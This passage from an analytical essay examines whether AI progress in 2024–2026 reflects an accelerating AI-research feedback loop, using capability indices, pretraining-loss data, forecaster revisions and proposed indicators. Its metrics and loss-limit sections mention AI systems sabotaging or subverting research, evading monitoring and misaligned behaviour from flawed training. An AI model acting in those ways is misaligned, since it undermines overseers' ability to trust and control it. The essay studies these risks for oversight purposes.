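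Kremer anticipates some of these objections. Random errors in the population figures would tend to hide the relationship he found, and the atlas's authors seem to have expected population to level off between major inventions, which would also bias the figures against his model. These are good answers to the charge that the data were built to fit a hyperbola, but they don't settle whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps.

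### Machines in place of births

Since the 1960s, a richer world has not automatically produced more people to do research. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that AI could restore the link between output and the number of researchers. If machines could do research, the world could spend its extra output on more of them, and their ideas would raise output again. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible cause of a new acceleration.

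If AI could do the work of researchers, falling birth rates would not rule out another takeoff. AI would also remove a long delay, since a child takes more than 20 years to become a researcher. The rising difficulty of research might not stop the feedback loop either. In Roodman's illustrative economy, where capital, population and skills all grow out of output, the drag from this difficulty, β, would have to exceed 10 to make a steady state stable. He estimates β at 4 for the United States, adapting figures from Bloom and colleagues.

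But the old loop's gain wouldn't carry over to the new one. Kremer's gain of 2 depends on how many people a given technology can feed, while the gain of a machine loop depends on how much research a given output can buy and how well machines do that research. The calibration of 0.56 for AI research is more relevant, despite its wide uncertainty, because it concerns the new mechanism. If some research tasks continue to need people, the old link between population and technology still matters, and Roodman notes that demographers expect population growth to slow or stop by 2100.

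## The accelerations in AI progress of 2024 and 2026

Data on AI progress, like the curve fitted to world population, show an acceleration but not its cause. Capability scores began to rise faster in 2024, and over a few months in 2026 OpenAI's models became much better at predicting text. A feedback loop can cause accelerations like these, but so can a new technique or a burst of spending.

### Eight curves on four measures

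Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up on four measures. Three were an index built from several mathematics tests, an index built from a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, and the ECI. The fourth was METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

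The researchers tried eight curves on each measure. The slowest was a single straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, like the 1960 population formula. They fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, compared its predictions with the data from the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

Progress sped up on three of the four measures, the exception being WeirdML. On those three, two straight lines predicted progress best, one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

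On any single measure, though, several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, and such curves can give completely different forecasts for the next few years. A pair of straight lines implies that progress changes pace once and is then steady again, while a hyperbola implies a takeoff. Epoch AI could therefore establish that progress had sped up, but not what kind of growth had replaced the old trend.

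The size of the change is also uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes a larger change in the time horizon, from doubling every seven months to doubling every three and a half months.

### Why 2024 needs no feedback loop

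Language models used to get most of their ability from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text. To train reasoning models, developers used much more reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check.

Measured AI capabilities rose abruptly at the end of 2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-4o scored about 130 in November 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142 a month later. This jump of about 12 points is larger than the margins of error on the older scores, which are several points wide.

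The faster pace after the jump has an ordinary explanation too. If reinforcement learning starts as a small part of the training budget, developers can increase it much faster than the budget as a whole. Suppose it starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every six months, while pretraining compute grows fourfold a year. The two would be equal after about 17 months. After that, reinforcement learning could grow only about as fast as the total budget, and much of the extra speed would disappear. (These figures are invented.)

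AI assistance was also too weak then to have doubled the pace of research. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Human researchers invented the new training method, and laboratories could pay for it from budgets that were already growing.

WeirdML, the only one of Epoch AI's measures that showed no acceleration, fits this account because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not trained for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The other three measures focus on mathematics and programming, where automatic checking is easy, and progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

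People were slow to recognise the change. METR's original report on time horizons mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, but only six data points supported it. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) still described that year's progress as only somewhat faster than the historical rate, and revised down the probability of AGI before 2029.

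### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The 2026 acceleration appears most clearly in pretraining loss, a base model's average error in predicting text. (A base model has finished pretraining but not reinforcement learning.) *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a test text, then average the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 0.6 would have a loss of 0.51.

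*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of what AI can do comes from the ability to predict, which these losses measure, and that other methods mainly make use of that ability.

METR fitted two connected straight lines to 13 of these models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that a typical prediction gives to the right token rises by about 2 percent a year at the earlier rate and about 17 percent a year at the later one. The loss fell more in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it.

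The ratio of seven depends as much on the slow period as on the fast one. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after the base model was finished. If the loss had fallen twice as fast before 2026, the ratio would be 3.5 with the same recent models.

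OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have hidden some of the earlier progress. Splitting the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens raises the loss per token by about 5 percent, even when the model predicts the code equally well. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test sample is small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely.

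### Possible causes of the fall

Researchers usually describe the relationship between loss and compute with a scaling law:

loss = E + c · C^(−α)

Here C is effective compute, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and c and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in C removes the same proportion of the loss above E, so each reduction is smaller than the last. Steady growth in effective compute should therefore make the loss fall more and more slowly, which is why the METR analysis treats a faster fall as surprising.

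The scaling law also makes it unlikely that OpenAI's pretraining went from its normal pace to seven times that pace. Over a short stretch, loss falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the increase in effective compute. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year before 2026, a fall seven times as steep would require it to grow about 10^7-fold a year, which isn't credible. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would have to grow about 17-fold a year, which is fast but possible for a company that is catching up.

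gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives an account of this kind. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, then described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's view, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas that had accumulated, and used compute that it had been unable to put to good use before. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 would leave time for further large training runs. This account needs no help from AI, and gw proposes it as the default explanation that any other has to beat, without claiming that it is certainly right.

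Better training data could also have contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using different combinations of public methods and public data from each year. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They measured efficiency by scores on fairly easy tests rather than by loss, and even the largest runs were tiny by current standards. Still, a company that found much better data, or trained on more code, could lower its loss on code quickly. AI can help select and write such data, so this explanation doesn't exclude a feedback loop.

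Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of time. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, larger training runs would explain the fall. If they lay well below it, OpenAI must have found better methods or data, and the remaining question would be how much AI helped find them.

### What the loss leaves out

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports the company's own pretraining losses, which also fall over time. The levels of the two companies' curves aren't directly comparable, because a loss depends on the test text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. A change of slope within one company's curve is therefore more informative than a gap between the curves.

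Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to Pachocki's proposal to use it as the basis for a limit on AI development. Kaplan argues that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and so does not measure much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would encourage laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning. Because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, it also did not reflect most of the acceleration of 2024. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

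Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the progress in open-weight reasoning models is not reflected in their loss. Among models with equal loss, ECI scores rose 52 percent as fast as the best open models' scores did, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

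In 2026, by contrast, the loss broke its trend but the ECI did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis, published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. For instance, a new base model might make better individual predictions but gain less from writing a long chain of reasoning, so its test scores would rise less than expected from its loss. METR presents this as a tentative note with less review than its usual research. If the hypothesis is right, a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss could go with a much smaller change in what the models can do.

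### Anthropic's separate acceleration

METR estimates that progress on Anthropic's own capability index sped up to 1.9 times its earlier pace (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Todd suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding tasks and long tasks than the ECI, which could explain why the two indices can give different results.

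METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes that one such factor may explain the whole change, namely that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. In public ECI data, the acceleration of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, then stayed about constant.

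This explanation is simpler because it uses one known cause for two similar events. If reinforcement learning produced Anthropic's first doubling and AI assistance then added its own effect, the pace should have risen a second time, unless the first effect happened to fade as the second grew. But METR also saw internal evidence that Anthropic redacted, and readers can't check whether that evidence rules out the simpler explanation.

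The published points also fit more than one curve. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data matched quite well with a one-off jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. METR had argued against a jump with no change of pace.

If METR's 80 percent figure is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers greatly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers an uplift of perhaps 10, while Kwa estimates about 2.5 from code written up to the middle of the year. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of around 12. Either the uplift rose very quickly after midyear or at least one of these methods is very inaccurate.

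Even a large uplift wouldn't show that the acceleration will sustain itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) greatly raised his estimate of the chance that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. A doubling of the pace rules out the strictest compute bottlenecks, but a shortage of experimental compute could still slow research later. Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI's role should conclude that research effort produces more progress than it used to. That follows only if the gain lasts, which it may not if reinforcement learning was a one-time opportunity.

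### No speed-up at Google DeepMind in October

Google DeepMind's engineers also use AI heavily, but the laboratory's October report found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

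A few weeks later, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. He said this in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true. AI could do a large share of the work behind each new model while the overall pace stayed the same, because rising difficulty offset the help. The pace could also have changed after October. The index is better evidence about acceleration than the interview, which gives no rate of progress to compare with the earlier rate. The index also shows that a laboratory's pace doesn't automatically double when AI writes most of its code.

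### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

A feedback loop in AI research should eventually speed up the discovery of better algorithms. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) used public records and found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in algorithms.

| Public record | 2025 | 2026 |
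| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities in cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities in Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers per month | 368 on average | 743 in July |

These counts exaggerate the change in useful discoveries. Most of the cURL vulnerabilities were low severity, and the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit grew much more slowly. The number of mathematics papers may also have grown faster than mathematical knowledge.

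METR examined seven long records of progress in algorithms. The chess engine Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year, and contributors credited a language model in only one accepted change, a speed-up of 0.6 percent. AI set a record in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, cutting the time by about 23 percent, but earlier improvements had been as large. Progress in the NanoGPT speedrun had become more regular since September 2025, but METR couldn't tell whether unattributed AI use was responsible.

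The result on algorithms is the most relevant of the three, because better algorithms contribute directly to AI research and finding a bug in Firefox mostly doesn't. It is evidence against a strong feedback loop in public research as of August. It is weaker evidence about the laboratories, which have good reason to keep efficiency gains secret. METR also suggests that people may have spent far more on using AI to search for vulnerabilities than for algorithms, or that current models are better at finding bugs.

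The mathematical results became much more striking in the autumn. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. The most resolved in any earlier year was four.

Such a burst can occur even if AI improves at a steady rate, because many problems may be of similar difficulty. Suppose the difficulty of 100 problems follows a bell curve, and AI's ability rises by one standard deviation a year. When its ability is two standard deviations below the average difficulty, it can solve about 2 of the problems. A year later it can solve about 16, and a year after that 50. It therefore solves about 14 new problems in the first year and 34 in the second.

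The proofs would form part of a feedback loop only if they helped to build better AI, and most of the famous problems have no obvious use for that. But the proofs are evidence that AI can produce original research where a computer or an expert can check the answer. Pachocki's post suggests that AI could conceivably bring a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Those advances would come after the fall in loss that OpenAI has already recorded. This timing fits gw's explanation of the fall a little better than it fits the explanation that a loop was already at full strength.

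### The threefold acceleration that forecasters considered

In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts gave a threefold acceleration before 2029 a median chance of 20 percent. Ten "superforecasters", people with very good records on general forecasting questions, gave it 8 percent.

The survey asked whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years to match that.

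The survey defined effective compute by asking how much more compute a team would have needed to match a later model using the earlier model's algorithms, with about three months to adapt them. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge whether the two models matched in economic value. METR avoided using loss because it doesn't capture improvements such as reasoning. The sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss therefore can't settle the question, even though it is more than threefold.

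The Anthropic data are more relevant but fall short of thousandfold annual growth in effective compute. At 6.5 ECI points for each factor of e in effective compute, that growth would add about 45 points a year. According to dprkay, the recent trend on Anthropic's index is about 29 points a year. The conversion is rough, since a point on one index may not equal a point on the other, and the faster pace has lasted only one year at one company. Still, a twofold acceleration this early makes a threefold one before 2029 look more likely than it did in 2025.

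The superforecasters' median forecast rose from 8 to 18 percent on the condition that AI outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, while the experts' barely moved, from 20 to 20.5 percent. The experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. There were so few participants, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, that one more person could have shifted these medians noticeably.

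### How forecasters revised their dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates. Its record since then shows how far such forecasts can move:

- In April 2025, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave a substantial chance that a "superhuman coder" would arrive by 2027. This is an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. An update in May moved the dates somewhat later.
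- In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later. Most of the shift came from changes to the group's model of automated research, not from new data.
- In November 2026, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates sharply earlier. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Before this update, even the most optimistic about speed had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029.

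The November update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

The original scenario predicted the speed-up better than the December revision might suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the twofold acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. If METR is right about the cause, that is a success for a forecast made in early 2025. But the group had moved away from those dates only months before the evidence began to support them, so its success depends partly on which version one checks.

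Other forecasters made similar revisions. Redwood Research lengthened its timeline in 2025 but then, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, nearly doubled its probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent. In February 2026, Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the predictions about software engineering she had made on 14 January already seemed much too conservative.

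The agreement among forecasters in November 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra, Mowshowitz and Davidson all wrote within a week of METR's assessment of Anthropic and drew on it directly, and the AI Futures Project published its update in the same week. If the redacted evidence behind that assessment has another explanation, several of these forecasters would have to reverse their updates at the same time.

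## Early indicators and how soon they could show a takeoff

Forecasters moved their dates in November 2026 largely because of capability scores and loss curves, which reveal an acceleration only after it has begun. Other figures could change sooner. Indicators of a feedback loop fall into four kinds:

- Inputs: what a laboratory spends on research, and how it divides the money among staff, experiments and inference.
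- Link strength: how strongly one step of the loop responds to the step before it, such as the extra research output from one more ECI point.
- Cycle time.
- Outcomes: pretraining loss, ECI scores and time horizons.

Measuring link strength can give earlier warning than measuring outcomes, because the gain determines whether growth speeds up and growth takes time to respond. Suppose outside inputs are fixed, growth starts at 1 per year, and the loop gain starts at 0.9 and rises by 0.05 each time A grows by a factor of e. Growth slows while the gain is below one, so it reaches its lowest point, about 10 percent below the starting rate, when the gain passes one after 2.1 years. It takes another 2.1 years to return to the starting rate. Someone who tracked only A would see a slowdown and then a recovery, and would miss the rise in the gain that could be measured from the first year.

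Inputs can also change early, because a laboratory decides what to buy before it knows the result. But they reflect what the laboratory expects from AI, and that expectation may be wrong.

### Fourteen metrics for automated research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Five come from experiments:

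- AI scores on research tasks
- comparisons of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams
- tests of whether a company's monitoring would catch an AI that had instructions to sabotage research
- tests for misaligned behaviour
- the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score

Two indicators come from surveys in which staff report how much AI helps them and what part it plays in major decisions, such as launching a training run. Three come from records of daily work, which show how researchers spend their time, how many defects turn up in AI-generated work, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. The last four describe the organisation: the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, how compute is divided, compute's share of research spending, and the list of actions that AI may take without approval.

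Several of these indicators measure human oversight and have little to do with the speed of the loop. None measures cycle time, although a laboratory could record the number of days between a method's first successful test and its use in a new model.

Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics lag because they record automation that has already happened. The metrics may also barely move when it matters most. If research needs fixed proportions of every task, raising the automated share of the work from 90 to 99 percent, only nine points, raises the maximum speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. Headcount could grow until shortly before full automation, because people become more valuable while they do the tasks AI can't.

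Compute's share of research spending is among the easiest of the 14 indicators to report, since companies already track research costs for tax purposes, but it is ambiguous because it also depends on the price of compute. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on researchers and $3 billion on compute has a share of 75 percent. If chip rental prices rise by 30 percent, as they did in early 2026, the share rises to about 80 percent with no change in automation.

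### What laboratories would have to publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data needed to estimate each factor in their three-factor condition. They identify three main gaps: the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories, the division of research spending, and direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances it produces. They also ask for separate staff numbers for researchers and engineers, figures on the compute used in post-training, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales.

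The table covers the figures that would do most to narrow the estimate of the gain, plus cycle time.

| Figure | Who holds it | What is public | How a company could distort it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research spending by input | Finance and computing teams | Estimates for experiments; the growth of OpenAI's share for coding inference, but not its level | Record research agents as product use, or the reverse |
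| Training compute of new models | The developer | Little since 2024 | Leave out discarded runs or the compute that generated training data |
| Research output per ECI point | Nobody yet | Staff polls about total uplift | Pick enthusiastic teams or output that is easy to count |
| Share of advances made by AI | Research managers, if they keep records | Scattered examples | Credit whoever wrote the instructions, or credit AI for minor help |
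| Cycle time | Engineering teams | Release dates | Use a model internally for months before announcing it |

The spending figures are probably the best place to start, because two of the three factors depend on them. Even a yearly figure for inference spending would replace a number outsiders now have to guess.

Companies might overstate their automation to impress investors and recruits, but Chan and colleagues point out that they might also understate it for fear of government intervention. The researchers suggest that outside organisations check the figures, and that companies report the most sensitive ones to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry totals.

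Access to the evidence would not settle everything. When METR assessed Anthropic, it kept the right to disclose that the company had redacted important evidence, so readers at least know what kind of information is missing. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

### Experiments that a laboratory could run

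Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how extra capability affects productivity. A laboratory could give half its teams the newest model and the other half an older one for a month, keep each team's chip allocation fixed, and have reviewers score the results without knowing which model each team used. Researchers might accept this more readily than METR's developers accepted working without AI.

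The two models should be several ECI points apart. If they differ by five points, teams with the newer model would get 54 percent more done at the rough estimate of 9 percent per point, and about 2.2 times as much done at the 15 percent threshold. Suppose teams' monthly output varies by about half from one team to another (a standard deviation of 0.5 in its logarithm). The study would then need about 40 teams in each group to separate the two possibilities by three standard errors. With models one point apart, it would need about 1,000 in each group. If every team switched models after a month, the study would need fewer teams, because it could compare each team's output under the two models.

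Such a trial would still have weaknesses. The value of some research becomes clear only after a large training run. Teams also share code, so those with the older model would benefit from the newer one, and the measured difference would be smaller than the real one.

To learn whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, a laboratory could vary the amount of both at random. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this is expensive and suggest two alternatives. One is to vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The other, which is the cheapest option, is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the answers were 1.4, 1.4 and 2 times, the separate effects would multiply to roughly the combined one, as in the Cobb-Douglas case. Answers of 1.1, 1.2 and 2 would mean that neither input is much use without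 the other. Managers could be as wrong about their teams as METR's developers were about themselves, but the survey would take only an afternoon.

### How long a gain of 1.1 would stay hidden

Suppose a laboratory publishes only an outcome measure. A new frontier model appears every two months and gives one reading of A, with an independent error of 10 percent. Outside inputs are fixed, and growth starts at 1 per year. After t years, the two candidate curves are

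gain of 1.0: ln A = t

gain of 1.1: ln A = −10 · ln(1 − t/10)

An analyst who doesn't know the starting level or growth rate has to estimate them from the same readings. With a gain of one, the logarithm of A follows a straight line, so we measure how far the other curve departs from its best-fitting straight line. To get the signal in standard errors, we add up the squared departures at each reading, take the square root and divide by the error of 0.1.

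| Time since the first reading | Readings | Sum of squared departures | Signal in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 7 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |
| 2 years | 13 | 0.006 | 0.8 |
| 3 years | 19 | 0.052 | 2.3 |
| 3 years 4 months | 21 | 0.093 | 3.1 |

When the two cases differ by three standard errors, a cut-off halfway between them gives the wrong answer about 7 percent of the time. Detection therefore takes about three years and four months. By then A has grown 58-fold and its growth rate has risen by half, though the idealised curve is still more than six years from reaching infinity. If the analyst knew the starting level and growth rate exactly, detection would take one year and ten months.

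A new model every month would shorten the wait by only four months, because the bend takes time to develop. Halving the error would shorten it by eight months. A gain of 1.2 would show up after two years and four months, by which time growth would have nearly doubled.

An error of 10 percent is also optimistic for current data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, an ECI score of 154.0, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. At 6.5 points per factor of e, the top of that interval corresponds to almost three times as much effective compute as the bottom. If it is a 95 percent interval, the error is about 30 percent, and detection takes nearly five years. Errors that affect every model equally would cancel out of the trend, so the true delay might be shorter.

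A more serious problem is that the test detects only a bend in the curve. A loop with a gain of one or less could produce the same curve if the laboratory were adding chips faster each year. However many models the analyst has, they need data on inputs to tell the two explanations apart.

Link measures can't settle such a close case either. If the drag is 1, a loop gain of 1.1 is also a returns-adjusted gain of 1.1, which is the product of Cunningham and colleagues' three factors. Telling that product from 1.0 with the same confidence would require knowing each factor to within about 2 percent, but published estimates of the returns to research differ twofold. Link measures are more useful further from the threshold. Errors of 10 percent in each factor would put the product off by about 17 percent, so a rise from 0.56 to 1 would be fairly clear.

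### Slower recovery near a threshold

Ecologists have proposed a warning sign that needs no estimate of the gain. Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in 2009 that a system such as a lake recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears a tipping point, which they called critical slowing down. The neutron count in Fermi's pile likewise took longest to settle just below the threshold.

Burtsev's model of AI research has the same property. If something pushes capability slightly off its path, and the reproduction number R is below one, the deviation shrinks at a rate of approximately

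v · σ · (1 − R) / (1 + v · σ · R · τ)

where v is the pace of progress, σ the hardening rate and τ the cycle time. The rate falls to zero as R reaches one. With v and σ both at 1 and a delay of half a year, half of a deviation disappears in under two years if R is 0.5, in about five years if R is 0.8 and in about ten if R is 0.9.

These times are too long for the method to work on data from frontier laboratories. Reasoning models have existed for about two years, so no one could tell a five-year recovery from a ten-year one. The calculation also assumes that the loop changes slowly compared with its recovery, but R could rise from 0.5 to 1 within a couple of years, before the first deviation had faded. Faster research would also hide the signal. If v doubled while R stayed at 0.8, recovery would take about three years instead of five, and the loop would look further from its threshold.

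The idea might work on a small, fast loop. A laboratory could let agents improve a training program over many short rounds, remove one of their improvements from some randomly chosen copies, and record how quickly those copies caught up. If catching up took longer with each new model, that would be evidence of a rising gain in that task. It would reveal little about the whole laboratory, where the loop also includes hiring, large experiments and chip deliveries.

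### Company thresholds for AI research

Three leading developers have safety frameworks that call for precautions when AI contributes enough to AI research. Chan and colleagues describe the thresholds as they stood in early 2026.

Anthropic's threshold is making two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. This measures an outcome, and it could be reached before or after takeoff. With a steady returns-adjusted gain of 0.5, feedback eventually doubles the pace that outside inputs alone would produce, so a fading loop can reach the threshold. But a loop that starts at the old pace with a gain of 1.1 takes five years to double its growth rate. Current evidence points to a fading loop, since METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled and most versions of the rough calibration put the gain below one.

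A test based on a full year of progress also detects a speed-up late. If the pace suddenly tripled, the total for the previous 12 months would take six months to reach double the old level. Anthropic has judged itself by how much of the speed-up AI caused, which is open to dispute when the estimate is close to the threshold, as the disagreement over 1.97 and 2 showed.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement when its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they could do in 2024. This is closer to measuring a link in the feedback loop. If each assistant contributed as much as a researcher, research labour would double, which by Greenblatt's rule of thumb would raise the pace of progress by 46 percent with compute fixed. OpenAI's threshold should therefore be reached before Anthropic's,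 and probably before takeoff. The fixed 2024 baseline helps because people used to good tools may forget how much they once did by hand.

Google DeepMind's framework recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. A company can test what a model could do before putting it to work, so this threshold could be the first of the three to be reached. But the timing depends on how evaluators interpret "significantly". Going by the laboratory's October report, its actual pace would not have met that standard.

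None of these thresholds measures the feedback loop's gain. A company could cross all of them even if its loop later fades, or have a gain above one while the speed-up is still too small to cross any. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, so a check at release may come too late. California law requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

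### Limits based on loss

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's test falls to between about 0.70 and 0.68.

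At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, OpenAI's loss would cross that window in under seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the earlier pace. With a new model every two months, one release could skip the whole window, so a limit would have to apply to forecasts made before training. Developers can make such forecasts from smaller runs, which is an advantage over thresholds that depend on what a finished model does.

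The limit would also need a common unit. Davidmanheim objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens than OpenAI does, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this problem.

Kaplan's objections are harder to address. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, he said that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability measure, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. He also argues that a developer could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. And he thinks that more reinforcement learning would raise the risk of misaligned behaviour, since there is evidence that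 flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents at Anthropic.

Kaplan would track three things besides loss: the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is the most relevant to takeoff. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories could spend a pause finding better training methods. Progress might then jump when the limit was lifted.

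No particular loss corresponds to a gain of one, so whether a loss limit would take effect before takeoff depends on where developers set it. The limit might still weaken the loop. Ivanov infers from the 52 percent figure for open models with equal loss that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result holds for closed models. If a limit also cut the response of capability to better algorithms to 52 percent of its usual level, a returns-adjusted gain of 1.1 would fall to about 0.57. At 75 percent, the top of Ivanov's range, it would fall to about 0.8. Both figures assume that laboratories don't move their effort into reinforcement learning, but Kaplan expects them to do so. If they did, the gain could pass one while pretraining loss stayed at the limit, and the loss curve would not show it.
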